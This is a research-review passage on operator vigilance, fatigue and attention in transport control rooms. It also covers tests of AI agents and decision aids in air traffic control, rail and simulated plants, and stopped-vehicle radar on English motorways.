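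### From the clock to the radar screen

Mackworth's test probably exaggerates the decline in attention that would occur in most control-room work. The double step lasted only a moment, whereas a stopped car stays on the motorway until somebody moves it, so an operator who misses it at first can still notice it later. Mackworth's watchers also had nothing else to do, and no colleague or alarm alerted them to a double step they had missed.

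Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone (1977), in *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance*, used a more realistic task. They worked for the FAA, which wanted to know whether controllers could still pay attention once computers did most of the controlling. For two hours, forty-eight male students watched a simulated radar screen showing 4, 8 or 16 aircraft. Ten times in each half-hour, an aircraft's altitude changed to 999 for up to a minute, and the student had to press a button.

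The students missed one signal out of 1,920 in the whole experiment. They took an average of 2.5 seconds to respond with 4 aircraft and 3.7 seconds with 8, and did not slow down significantly over the two hours. With 16 aircraft they took an average of 7.6 seconds, and did become slower. Their quickest responses stayed about as quick, but the average of their slowest ones grew from 17 seconds in the first half-hour to 23 in the last. Thackray and colleagues took this as a sign of more frequent lapses in attention, since general tiredness should have slowed the quick responses too.

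An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers about 1.5 km in those six extra seconds. The delay would hardly matter for two aircraft ten minutes from a conflict, but it could determine whether two aircraft collide on a runway.

The amount of slowing varied in other radar experiments. Thackray and colleagues describe one by Adams and colleagues in which responses slowed by about a second over three hours, whether the screen showed 6 symbols or 36. In another, by Howell and colleagues, the average response time to a rare change among 32 symbols rose from 8 seconds to 22 in 100 minutes. Nobody has a good explanation for the difference. Together, these experiments suggest that people rarely miss a plain, lasting signal on an uncluttered screen, even after hours of watching, but may find it late on a crowded one. However, the students were not controllers, and a real conflict between aircraft is harder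 to recognise than a row of nines.

### Camera operators at work

*Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance* (Donald, Donald and Thatcher, 2015) is the study most directly relevant to control rooms because its participants were full-time camera operators. The 42 operators were asked to watch a 90-minute video and report four types of behaviour. As a group, they showed no vigilance decrement.

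The researchers then tested 31 novices and divided the working operators into generalists and specialists by the kind of surveillance they did in their jobs. The performance of the novices and generalists declined during the video, while that of the specialists held steady for the first hour and then improved. The flat average for the 42 operators had therefore combined the generalists' decline with the specialists' improvement.

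Specialised experience may protect people from the decrement, but the study compared different people, so the difference could have other causes. People who are good at watching screens may be more likely to get specialist jobs or stay in them. Some specialists may also have found the video more like their daily work than the generalists did.

The participants detected only 50% of the target behaviours and raised many false alarms. This is more worrying than the decline. If detection fell from 90% to 80% over a watch in one control room but stayed at 50% in another, the second would have no vigilance decrement but would miss more than three times as many hazards. Giving its operators a break every 20 minutes might not improve detection.

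Detection is low partly because operators have so much to watch. *See no evil*, by Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues, reviews research on surveillance operators, including observations and interviews in British control rooms. Some operators had up to 50 screens to watch, and one person could be responsible for up to 175 cameras. In experiments, people perform noticeably worse when monitoring as few as four scenes at once. An operator who watched four feeds at a time and divided the time equally among 175 cameras would watch each one for about 2% of a shift.

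Operators spend more time watching places where they expect trouble, and trained operators tend to spend more time on a single feed of their choice than on a display of many scenes. This is sensible if their expectations are accurate. Hodgetts and colleagues also report that operators follow personal biases, such as watching young men in hooded tops, and can miss something more serious on another screen.

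These operators were mostly looking for crime, where it's often unclear what counts as suspicious. A stopped car or a person on the track is easier to define. Air traffic controllers also direct the aircraft they watch, while camera operators have no influence over the people on the screen. The 50% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to a signal box or a control tower, but it shows that people employed to watch a screen can still miss what happens on it.

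### Unexpected and rare events

People can miss something obvious in a scene they are watching. Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014), in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness*, showed simulated security footage to 84 infantry soldiers who monitored cameras as part of their duties and 87 civilians who had never done so. The viewers had to describe any suspicious behaviour aloud. While they were following an apparent drug deal and a bicycle theft, a woman walked into the back of the scene and looked straight into the camera. In one version she left a suspicious parcel on the ground, and in another she was dressed as a pirate with a parrot.

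She was visible for nine seconds, and 66% of the viewers didn't notice her. The miss rate was 79% for the pirate and 55% for the woman with the parcel. The soldiers' experience did not make them any better at noticing. The viewers' spoken descriptions during the clip showed a similar pattern, so they had not simply forgotten what they saw. In a pilot test, all 20 people who had been told what to look for spotted her.

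The parcel result matters more for safety, since security operators are supposed to notice unattended parcels. But the scene was deliberately busy and the viewers were talking continuously, so the experiment is a fair model of an operator absorbed in one incident when a second begins. It is weaker evidence about a quiet night when nothing is happening on the screens.

An automated system would not be distracted by the bicycle theft, but it might still fail to report the parcel if its designers had not thought of parcels.

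People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they know exactly what they are looking for. Näsholm and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search simulated X-ray images of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Signal detection theory predicts a rise of this kind, because the best cutoff goes up as signals become rarer. An ideal observer with a d′ of 3 who tries to make as few mistakes as possible would miss 7% of targets at a prevalence of 50%, 22% at 10% and 51% at 1%. Wolfe's volunteers missed fewer than that at the two lower rates, so their results needn't mean that they had stopped trying. Miss rates like theirs would still be a serious problem in any job where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

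Hazards in transport are usually much rarer than one check in a hundred, so operators may miss more than 30% of them. But the luggage experiment can't show how much higher the share would be, and a signaller looking at a level crossing has an easier search than someone looking for a weapon in a packed suitcase.

The rarity of signals may also explain part of the vigilance decrement. Experimenters often train people with frequent signals and then test them with infrequent ones. The volunteers report too often at first and become more cautious as they learn how rare signals are. Craig analysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for this account. If he is right, some of the decline in the laboratory comes from people adjusting to the task, which experienced operators did long ago. Those operators would start each watch cautious, so their detection rate would be lower from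 the outset and have less room to fall. This fits the lack of an overall decline among the 42 camera operators, though not the decline among the generalists.

### Sleep loss and tired drivers

Poor sleep affects an operator's attention at work. The standard laboratory measure of this effect is the psychomotor vigilance task, in which a person presses a button as soon as a timer starts running. Researchers usually count any response of half a second or longer as a lapse. *The vigilance decrement* reports moderate to large effects on this task after a night without sleep or a loss of about four hours. A three-minute version is enough to detect these effects.

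These results establish that sleep loss impairs people's reactions, but they don't show how large the effect is in a control room. Half a second is a small part of a 40-second response chain. The effect would be much larger if a tired operator misjudged an alert, forgot a train or fell asleep, but the button test doesn't measure any of these.

Field studies can get closer to real work, but they have drawbacks. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues, 2026) tested professional train drivers, 14 in a simulator and six others on a real track in Saxony closed to other traffic. Each driver drove for 15 minutes, spent an hour on a demanding memory task, then drove for another 15 minutes. The drivers had to sound the horn whenever they saw an orange target beside the track.

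Drivers rated themselves sleepier after the memory task, with the average rising on a nine-point scale from 3.2 to 5.5 in the simulator and from 2.2 to 3.3 on the real track. But their reactions did not slow down. The average time to sound the horn fell from 4.5 seconds to 3.7 in the simulator and from 11.7 seconds to 3.5 on the track, although usable track times came from only three drivers. No change was statistically significant in the study's tests.

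Bosch and colleagues think the drivers probably got better at spotting the targets, which would hide any slowing due to fatigue. Alternatively, drivers who felt tired may have made a special effort. A comparison group that rested for the hour would have helped separate these explanations. The study had too few drivers to show that fatigue is harmless. It also tested an hour of hard thinking, while the concern about control rooms is mostly night shifts, short sleep and long quiet periods.

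In both the simulator and the real train, drivers breathed more slowly on the second drive and the interval between their heartbeats varied more, as the researchers expected of people who were less alert. Brain activity, blinking and sweating showed no clear pattern of fatigue. However, the two groups of drivers differed in age, and drivers on the real track controlled the train's speed themselves, while the simulator controlled it automatically. Vibration also shook cables loose, and several sensors failed. A device that detects tiredness in a quiet laboratory may therefore be of little use in a moving cab, though vibration would not be a problem in a control room.

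Self-reports of fatigue should be treated with caution, because how the drivers felt did not match how they performed. Studies that ask operators whether they are tired can measure how tired they feel, but not how many hazards they miss. People may also play down their tiredness if they fear being sent home, or exaggerate it if they want a better roster. To support the fatigue argument, researchers would need to match operators' sleep and shifts with their errors or response times on the job. The reports of American controllers falling asleep at work are better evidence than a questionnaire in one respect, because they describe a clear failure to watch the screen rather than a rating of tiredness.

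Simple checks that an operator is awake also have limits. Train drivers often have to press a pedal or handle regularly to show that they are alert, but Bosch and colleagues cite older studies in which drivers learned to do this automatically and kept doing it correctly when their vigilance had dropped.

Automation can also add to fatigue. Bosch and colleagues describe a study by Brandenburger and colleagues that compared two levels of train automation. At the first level, the train accelerates and brakes by itself while a driver in the cab watches for problems. At the second, higher level, the train no longer needs a driver in the cab. People reported a lower workload but more fatigue with the first level. If the same happens in control rooms, automating half of an operator's job could make the other half more tiring.

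### Breaks, staffing and better tasks

If operators tire of watching, employers can shorten their watches. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, or even a telephone call mid-session, reduced or removed the decline in volunteers' performance. Telling the volunteers how they were doing also worked, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

Jenkins tested much shorter pauses in 1958. His volunteers watched a version of Mackworth's clock and also responded to flashes of light. Without pauses, they missed more signals and responded more slowly as time passed. A 30-second pause every five minutes markedly reduced both effects. Such pauses take up about a tenth of the working time, and in a control room somebody else would have to keep watch during them.

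The speed of the decline limits how much rotating operators can help. Suppose detection starts at 85%, falls steadily to 75% over half an hour and then stays there. Someone who watches for two hours detects about 76% of signals on average. If a fresh colleague takes over every half-hour, the average rises to 80%, and with a change every 15 minutes it reaches 82.5%. These figures assume that a break restores people completely. Rotation would therefore recover up to six percentage points, but at least 17.5% of signals would still go undetected, mostly for reasons unrelated to time spent watching.

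Rotating operators needn't take twice as many staff, because they have plenty of other work, such as calling contractors, that they could do between turns at monitoring. But each handover takes time, and the person taking over has to learn where the trains or aircraft are. Frequent rotation is easier to justify for someone scanning cameras than for a controller tracking a dozen planes.

Changing the task can improve detection more than changing the person doing it. People detect signals better when the signals are stronger or last longer, up to about four seconds. They also do better when a signal combines sound and image than when it uses only one. In one experiment described by the National Academies, researchers made the sounds louder halfway through a watch, and people detected more signals for the rest of it. An alert that stays on the screen and sounds a tone until somebody acknowledges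 it uses all these findings and doesn't require artificial intelligence.

Giving operators more to do is a less reliable way to maintain their attention. Jerison found that when people had to watch three displays at once, their performance declined from the first signal. Several studies by Adams and colleagues, using 6 to 36 sources of signals, found little or no decline over several hours, although people still missed signals. Gawron cites research that rejects the idea that watching is undemanding and that people doing it need more stimulation. Participants in the cybersecurity task also found watching demanding, rating its mental effort at about 80 out of 100.

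More frequent signals help. Howell and colleagues found that the slowing on their crowded screen disappeared when changes came about twice as often. Real hazards can't be scheduled, but a manager could insert test images and tell operators afterwards which ones they missed. This would also provide the feedback that worked in Mackworth's experiments, which is otherwise hard to give because control rooms have no record of the hazards that everyone missed.

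Gawron warns that false signals may lead operators to ignore real ones and may mislead them about the state of the system. The evidence is mixed. In a study of a system for detecting traffic incidents, Mitta and Folds found that operators performed better when the system raised many false alarms, provided that it also detected most incidents quickly. But in a radar experiment, irrelevant signals made people much slower to respond to real ones. Test images in a live control room would also need a safeguard to prevent operators from sending patrols in response to them.

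Training poses a similar trade-off. According to the National Academies, people who train with frequent signals later detect more of them, however common signals are on the job. Gawron reports that such training makes new operators' performance fall further during a watch, because they expect more signals than they get. Both findings could be true, since operators who detect more signals at the start of a watch can decline further and still detect more at the end. Practice on the right task may help more than changing how often signals appear in training. Fisk and Schneider gave people several hundred trials, until they responded to a target automatically, and their performance then stayed stable throughout the watch.

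None of these measures replaces lost sleep. For that, control rooms need enough staff to leave proper gaps between shifts. The measures also do little for the operator with 175 cameras, since watching every feed would take 44 people at a time, at four feeds each. The case for software that checks all the cameras and picks out the few worth looking at is much stronger there than where a rested signaller watches four level crossings.

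## Experiments comparing operators, machines and the two together

Software that watches every camera without a break is an improvement only if it handles hazards at least as well as the operator would. The most direct test is to compare how people and machines respond to the same hazards. Several recent tests of AI in transport control come close to this, but they measure the machine against an exam standard, a transcript or a list of technical requirements, not against people doing the same task. Two studies of people working with AI advice do have comparison groups, but they are set in the control room of a simulated chemical plant.

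### AI agents take a trainee controller's exam

Researchers at Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, have built a digital twin of British airspace, a simulation that copies real sectors, aircraft and procedures. Software agents can direct the simulated traffic. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how NATS instructors marked two of these agents against the standards for new controllers. According to the paper, no existing system makes a controller's decisions, and the closest, a prototype called ARGOS from the European agency Eurocontrol, is not yet in operation.

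Human trainees spend five months on the basic course, which includes about 30 simulator exercises in an imaginary airspace called Medway. For the exam, each agent directed traffic in three 30-minute exercises that it had not practised on. An instructor watched and graded its safety, control of the aircraft, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. A separate assessor then read the instructors' reports and decided whether each skill was satisfactory. A candidate has to be satisfactory in every skill to pass.

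Hawk uses rules and Falcon uses an evolutionary algorithm, rather than neural networks. Hawk's developers drew up its rules from training materials and interviews with experts. Falcon's algorithm plans a route for every aircraft by repeatedly varying its plans and keeping the better ones.

| Agent and exam date | Safety | Control of aircraft | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
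| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

In January, three aircraft left Hawk's sector at the wrong height. The developers then changed Hawk's rules so that it identified conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position sooner. In August, every aircraft left at the agreed height.

Despite the failing grades for safety, the assessor commented that both agents kept aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, as the course requires. But trainees also have to "ensure" separation, which means giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more. If one aircraft has to climb through the height of another that it is about to pass, a trainee would stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until the two had passed. An agent might calculate that they will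 miss each other by six miles and let the climb continue. It may well be right, but only if the wind, the climb rate and the pilot's reaction are all as it expects. The assessor counted six occasions when Hawk failed to ensure separation, and one unsafe instruction.

This rule would matter even more if a person were the backup for the agent. If the agent froze while two aircraft at the same height were 40 nautical miles apart and flying straight towards each other at 480 knots each, they would be within 5 nautical miles of each other in about two minutes and ten seconds. A controller would have that long to notice the failure, understand the traffic, choose a solution and get at least one pilot to turn. The controller would have much longer if the agent had already put the aircraft at different heights. The agents therefore failed on the rule that would make it practical for a person to take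 over from them.

The absence of lost separation is weak evidence in any case, because each round of the exam lasted only an hour and a half. The calculation used earlier for failure-free tests gives 95% confidence only that an agent loses separation less than twice an hour in similar traffic.

The exam also doesn't show whether the agents did better or worse than people. To check that the marking was consistent, Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently score each of 19 half-hour runs, some done by human trainees and others by agents. Agreement was 0.64 on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), and the instructors were about as consistent on the agents as on the trainees. But Carvell and colleagues don't publish the trainees' scores, only the standard expected of real students, which is mostly full marks in each exercise.

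The exam was easier for the agents in one respect, because they sent instructions through a computer interface and couldn't mishear a pilot or be misheard. The examiners did not mark communication. The standard was that of a trainee after five months, well below a working controller's.

One agent also had trouble running in real time. Richard Cannon, who leads AI research at NATS, explained in *Exploring the potential of AI*, published by CANSO, the trade association for air navigation providers, that the team had to limit how far ahead the agent planned to make it fast enough. It then responded quickly but struggled with long-term planning, and failed. Cannon blamed a lack of processing power and expected better code to fix the problem. He may be right, but until then the agent, like a hurried controller, can respond faster only by planning less far ahead. Response times for such a system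 therefore mean little without a measure of how good the responses were.

Karp and Iannotta report in the magazine Aerospace America that Bluebird's researchers have scheduled a more direct comparison, a "shadow" trial, for 2026. An agent receives the same live information as the controllers at Swanwick, NATS's centre in southern England, but sends its instructions to simulated copies of the aircraft. The researchers then compare its work with the controllers' work. No result seems to be public yet. In an earlier trial with recorded traffic, an agent handled the airspace between 20,000 and 30,000 feet above London while human controllers handled the layer above and then commented on the agent's work. The Turing Institute called the results promising, but the two layers contained different traffic, so the trial couldn't show whether the agent or the humans controlled traffic better.

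In the shadow trial, as soon as the agent gives an instruction that the controller didn't, its simulated aircraft leaves the path of the real one, and everything after that depends on the simulation's accuracy. In the exam exercises, the digital twin reproduced recorded paths closely, to within about 0.3 nautical miles on average. However, those recordings came from the training college's simulators, where the wind and the pilots are more predictable than over London.

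Other Bluebird work is at an earlier stage. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) sets out plans to put another agent through the same assessment, with instructors also judging whether they recognise the logic behind its decisions. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) excludes live use from its scope and predicts that the first benefits will come from applications that don't control aircraft.

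### Language models on the radio

The Bluebird agents didn't have to talk to pilots, which is a large part of a controller's job. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine language models could supply the controllers' side of a real radio conversation. The conversation had 36 exchanges and took place during a small Cessna's sightseeing tour of San Francisco Bay. The researchers gave each model the pilot's words one transmission at a time and compared its replies with what the controllers had said.

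The researchers varied how detailed the models' instructions were and whether the models received a full transcript of another flight as an example. They also varied whether the record of the conversation so far contained the model's own earlier replies or the real controllers'. Across all the combinations, the models had to produce 19,440 replies.

The models reliably sounded like controllers but were weaker on the content, such as which frequency the pilot should use next. The example transcript helped, but longer lists of rules did not. The most heavily scripted instructions gave the worst results because the models' mistakes accumulated as the conversation went on. In one run, a model kept acknowledging messages and replied "Roger" when it should have ended the radar service and handed the pilot over to the next airport. When the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with the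 real controllers' words, it gave the right airport and frequency.

This result complicates the attention argument. Software doesn't get bored, but a language model can still perform worse as a session goes on, because each reply depends on the ones before it. A rest break would not help, because the model needs an accurate record of what has happened, which a working system would have to get from a source other than the model.

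The only human comparison was with the controllers on that one flight, whose words also served as the correct answers. Another controller might have scored lower for giving different but equally safe replies. Ghazanfari and colleagues partly addressed this by having another language model grade the replies on seven operational points and checking its grades against a human expert's. But the pilot's lines were fixed, so a wrong instruction had no effect on the flight. The test measures how closely a model can imitate a controller on an ordinary flight, not how it would handle a hazard. Developers have since released more capable models.

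Ghazanfari and colleagues mention another group's test that is closer to hazard detection. The group gave six models that can interpret images the radio calls, weather reports, aircraft tracks and charts for the area around airports without a control tower. The models had to distinguish normal situations from dangerous ones, and the reported F1 score was above 0.85. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alerts that are real, and a perfect score is 1.

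The same models would score much lower in real traffic if danger were rarer there than in the test, because a larger share of their alerts would be false. Controllers would probably also score below 1 on such a test, but researchers would need to give them the same cases to measure how far below.

### Emergency handling on a Spanish railway

In *Intelligent emergency management system for railway transport*, Balboa, Abreu and colleagues (2021) tested SIGNAL, a system that helps control-centre operators deal with incidents, on a 49-kilometre commuter line in Cantabria, northern Spain. Sensors on the train raise an alarm after events such as a fire, a heavy impact or a derailment. The operator phones the driver to verify the alarm. The software then works out which emergency services to call, where they can reach the track, when they will arrive and how long the passengers will need to get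 off.

The researchers staged a derailment, a fire and an emergency stop for a car on a level crossing, using equipment that simulated the train's signals. SIGNAL met its designers' requirements in all three cases. Balboa and colleagues conclude that it would "drastically reduce evacuation, intervention and decision times", but they did not test operators handling the same emergencies without it, and they report no measured response times.

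The claim is plausible, particularly for finding the nearest access point, a task on which Balboa and colleagues say emergency services waste a lot of time. A simple experiment could test it by giving one group of operators the existing written plan and another group SIGNAL, then timing how long each group takes to send the right services to the right place. Even a good result would mostly concern rescue, because in two of the three staged cases the train had already derailed or caught fire when the alarm went off. In the level-crossing case, the driver had braked before the control centre knew about the car.

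### AI advice in a simulated control room

Machines that aren't ready to do the whole job may still be able to advise the people who do it. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues studied this with 47 people in a simulated formaldehyde plant (*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, 2024). Each person dealt with three faults in sessions of 15 to 18 minutes. Everyone had the written procedures on screen, and about half also had an AI panel that identified the cause of a fault, sometimes before the alarm, and listed the steps to take.

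Some steps required a number, such as how far to open a valve. Software trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) supplied this number. The panel showed it if it fell inside a range calculated by a separate model, which the designers had built from expert knowledge. Otherwise, the panel showed the range.

The people with AI advice reacted sooner, brought the plant back to normal sooner and had fewer alarms. The consequences for the plant were about the same in both groups. But Abbas and colleagues also report that the AI group scored lower on overall performance, which they describe as how correctly people stabilised the system. If so, the advice made operators faster but worse at stabilising the system, which would be a serious warning for transport.

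That finding is doubtful. Elsewhere in the paper, overall performance is a grade based on recovery time, so the group that recovered faster should have had the higher score. The data may have used low numbers for good grades. Abbas and colleagues also read the difference off a chart of averages, without a significance test. Their results on situational awareness, meaning how well people understood what the plant was doing, are inconsistent too. It rose with AI advice according to the abstract, but fell according to the comparison of the two groups.

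A later analysis, *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite on overall performance. It used the same simulator and the same three faults with 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, and analysed results from 87. The first group had paper procedures and an unfiltered list of alarms. The second group had alarm filtering, the third had filtering and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both plus AI advice. Two of the faults were fairly simple, while the other set off a flood of alarms.

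| Aid added | Effect in the two simpler faults | Effect in the alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm filtering | Fewer alarms in one fault, no faster | Kept control for longer, fewer failures |
| On-screen procedures | Faster response in one fault | No clear improvement |
| AI advice | Faster reaction and recovery in both, fewer alarms | No clear improvement |

With AI advice, people got better overall performance grades in both simpler faults. The grade in those faults depends on recovery time, so this is the same finding as the faster recovery. In one of them, the consequences for the plant were also less serious. The advice made no significant difference to the share of people who failed in any of the three faults.

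In the alarm flood, people given AI advice acknowledged more alarms, but the advice had no other significant effect. Amazu and colleagues made 34 comparisons between the groups with and without the advice, and chance alone would produce one or two significant results from that many at the usual 5% threshold. Operators have little time to read alarms during a flood, and probably little time to read advice about them. Filtering out the less important alarms helped more in the flood, and it is a much simpler technology.

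The two papers share several authors and may well share some participants, so they don't count as independent experiments. Abbas and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which 32 graduate students had to identify the right procedure for faults in a nuclear plant. A support system reduced their errors and decision time by about a quarter. AI advice for single, well-understood faults therefore seems to make people faster, and sometimes more accurate.

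Some of these findings should apply to transport. Signallers and metro controllers also have to find the cause behind a set of alarms and choose a procedure, and a power failure that stops a dozen trains can set off many alarms at once. The sizes of the effects are less likely to carry over. Plant operators can try a setting, watch the pressure for a minute and adjust it, whereas a signaller who sends a train onto an occupied track may have no chance to correct the mistake. The participants were also mostly students, with an average age of 25, and their sessions were too short to show the effects of fatigue.

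### Taking over when automatic control fails

The chemical plant experiments also tested how well people work as a fallback. In each fault, participants had to switch a control from automatic to manual. Amazu and colleagues measured the takeover time, from the start of the fault to the switch. AI advice shortened the takeover in the two simpler faults but not significantly in the alarm flood. Neither alarm filtering nor on-screen procedures significantly shortened it in any fault.

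These conditions favoured a quick takeover, because the fault began a minute into each session and the participants were there to deal with faults. Someone who supervises a driverless train might wait months for one. Amazu and colleagues share Bainbridge's worry that operators lose track of a process while they monitor it. A fair test for transport would introduce the failure late in a long, quiet shift.

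Operators also have more to do after switching to manual. In the alarm flood, participants then had to keep the reactor from overheating until the end of the session, while an imaginary engineer repaired the cooling system. Suppose the remote supervisor of a driverless car takes 4 seconds to press the takeover button and another 8 to understand the scene well enough to steer. At 50 km/h, the car travels 56 m before the supervisor has control and 167 m before the supervisor is ready to steer. Reporting only the 4 seconds would make the response look three times as fast as it is. This is a strong reason to have the vehicle stop by itself before requesting help.

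An operator acting as a fallback also has to notice when the machine is wrong. Abbas and colleagues tracked where people looked during the faults and found that those with the AI panel concentrated more on its suggestions than on the full procedures. Some followed the panel alone, while others checked it against the procedures. People who said they trusted the AI more also reacted faster.

Checking less is efficient when the advice is right, and Abbas and colleagues treated the advice in their experiment as optimal. If the panel had named the wrong valve, the people who reacted fastest might have done the most damage. The experiment can't show how many would have noticed the error, so its speed results reflect the benefit of trusting a machine but not the possible harm. To measure automation complacency, researchers have to make the machine fail, but rarely enough that people don't expect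 it.

Experiments that test whether people notice an unexpected failure need many participants, because the first failure puts each person on guard and so each person provides only one yes-or-no result. If 90% of people notice the failure under one design and 70% under another, researchers need about 60 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Amazu and colleagues had 23 in each group, which was enough to find large differences in reaction time but would be too few to reliably detect a difference like this one.

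### When two do worse than one

It is tempting to assume that a person and a machine together must do at least as well as either alone. A short calculation shows why they may not. Suppose the machine's advice is right in a share m of cases. The operator wrongly rejects a share a of the good advice, and spots and corrects a share b of the bad advice. The pair is then right in this share of cases:

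m(1 − a) + (1 − m)b

The operator and machine together are more accurate than the machine alone only if b/a is greater than m/(1 − m), where m is the probability that the machine is right, and b and a are the probabilities that the operator overrules bad and good advice. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the operator has to be more than nine times as likely to overrule bad advice as good advice. An operator who corrects half of that machine's mistakes but rejects 10% of its good advice lowers accuracy to 86%. If the operator alone would have been right 80% of the time, the pair is more accurate than the operator but less accurate than the machine.

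The required ratio rises steeply as machines improve. If a machine is right 99% of the time, an operator who corrects half of its mistakes can reject no more than about 0.5% of its good advice before the pair does worse than the machine alone. With a poor machine, the pair can do worse than the operator alone. If the machine is right only 70% of the time, and the same operator corrects half of the bad advice but rejects 10% of the good, the pair is right 78% of the time. That is better than the machine alone but slightly worse than the operator alone.

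A person and a machine do best together when they make different mistakes and the person can tell which of them is right in a given case. For example, a controller who looks at an aircraft's landing gear through the tower window has information that the cockpit indicators don't provide. An operator who gets only the information the machine has, and gets it later, has much less to add.

The calculation counts every mistake equally, but in many transport decisions some mistakes are more serious than others. Over 1,000 cases, the operator working with the 90% machine changes 90 correct decisions to wrong ones and corrects 50 wrong ones. If each new mistake delays a train by five minutes and each correction keeps a train off an occupied track, the railway should keep the operator despite the lower score. If the operator is instead cancelling real alarms and correcting needless stops, the railway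 would be safer without the operator's review. Researchers who compare operator-machine pairs with machines alone should therefore report needless stops and missed dangers separately.

The results from the simulated plant can't show which case is more common. Abbas and colleagues found that people who departed further from the AI's recommended setting took longer to recover. But the researchers treated the recommendation as optimal, so an operator in their experiment could gain nothing by overruling it. Departing from the recommendation also may not have caused the slower recovery, since people who were already struggling would both miss the recommended setting and recover late.

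Traffic managers who use the FAA's SMART software have to judge advice of this kind. In his interview with KUNR, Buckendorf compared the software to a chess aid that helps managers see four or five moves ahead. A manager's veto improves the system only if the manager can tell a bad recommendation from a good one they hadn't thought of, which is hard when the recommendation combines so much data. Buckendorf's company already supplies a similar tool, Flyways AI, to flight dispatchers at Alaska Airlines and other carriers. If those airlines keep records of rejected recommendations, researchers could check how often the dispatchers were right to reject them.

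### Showing operators what the automation is doing

Designers can try to help people judge automation better by showing them more clearly what it is doing. In *User-Centered Design for Railroad Automation*, Cowen, Haaren and colleagues (2026) propose a display for this purpose called the Automation Awareness Assistant. They designed it for drivers in locomotive cabs, but expect that the idea could extend to other transport systems. The US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety, funded the project. The work ran from August 2022 to February 2023, and the FRA published the report in April 2026.

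Cowen and colleagues describe a problem that will be familiar to many control-room operators. Companies add each new automated function on top of older equipment, so the driver has to combine information from several displays that nobody has organised around the driver's tasks to work out what the train is doing. They note that human factors still contribute to accidents on trains with automation on board, and that badly designed automation can cause errors by confusing its users.

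They analysed the driver's tasks and described how the display should work on a normal trip from one yard to the next. They concluded that drivers need help to detect, classify and deal with abnormalities while automated functions control the train, especially when the workload is high. The display would gather the information for each task in one place, show the state of the automated functions and suggest what to do about a possible fault. The driver could then adapt to what the automation was doing or override it.

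There is no evidence yet that the assistant works, because the first phase of the project produced only a design concept. Cowen and colleagues left the prototype and user tests to a second phase, which would end with a version ready for trials in a simulated locomotive.

The chemical plant results suggest that those trials should include several faults at once, because the assistant is meant to help most when drivers are busy, but the AI panel made no clear difference when its users were busiest. The trials should also include at least one wrong suggestion, to test whether the display helps drivers catch the automation's mistakes or only follow its advice faster. One group of drivers should have nothing new except a filtered list of alarms, since a more elaborate display ought to do better than that before railways pay for it.

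## Detecting stopped vehicles on English motorways

On some English motorways, roadside radar already detects stopped vehicles and alerts control-room operators. Engineers have measured how many stopped vehicles the radar detects and how quickly operators respond to the alerts.

### The hazard and the radar

On "all lane running" motorways, National Highways has turned the hard shoulder into a permanent traffic lane. Drivers who break down should try to reach an emergency area, a lay-by beside the road, but some have to stop in a live lane. *Stationary Vehicle Detection System (SVD) Monitoring* (Tyler, Simpson and Hoose, 2016) cites an official estimate that removing the hard shoulder more than triples the off-peak risk from vehicles stopped in live lanes.

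A stopped car is most dangerous in light traffic. In heavy traffic, a queue soon forms behind it, and sensors detect the queue and automatically lower the speed limit on the approach. At night there may be no queue, so the next driver arrives at full speed without a warning.

The radar tracks moving vehicles and compares the scene with a stored map of the background. If a vehicle stays still for more than 12 seconds, software sends the control room an alert with its location. Radar works in the dark and in fog, but a lorry or a concrete barrier can hide a car from it. It also can't detect objects directly underneath, so a unit mounted 5 m up has a blind spot on the ground about 20 m in radius.

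In the system now in service, an alert automatically puts "Report of obstruction" on two message signs before the location. The Office of Rail and Road, the regulator that monitors National Highways, reported in its *Second annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2023) that 97% of 1,719 alarms changed a sign as intended. Drivers therefore get a general warning within seconds, but the rest of the response still needs an operator, including setting the red X that closes the lane.

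### The M25 trial

Tyler and colleagues at the consultancy IBI Group evaluated the radar on 13 km of the M25 for 57 days between December 2015 and February 2016. The 27 units stood about 500 m apart. To find out what the radar missed, the evaluators watched more than 1,700 hours of night-time camera footage and found 294 stopped vehicles.

The system had reported 192 of the stopped vehicles. The evaluators excused 62 of the misses and counted them as detections. The published detection rate of 86.4%, plus or minus 3.9 percentage points, depends heavily on that decision. In 25 of the excused cases, the system had withheld the alert because warning signs were already on. Another 16 vehicles were out of the radar's range, and in 11 cases operators had switched off alerts, for example because of roadworks.

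| Treatment of the 62 excused misses | Calculation | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as detections | 254 of 294 | 86.4% |
| Leave them out | 192 of 232 | 82.8% |
| Count them as misses | 192 of 294 | 65.3% |

Leaving out the excused cases gives the fairest test of the radar itself. The margin of error is then about 5 percentage points, so the true detection rate could still be below the 80% that the road authority required. The lowest figure, which counts the excused cases as misses, is too harsh because traffic already had a warning in many of them. But it better reflects the experience of a driver who breaks down where the radar doesn't reach.

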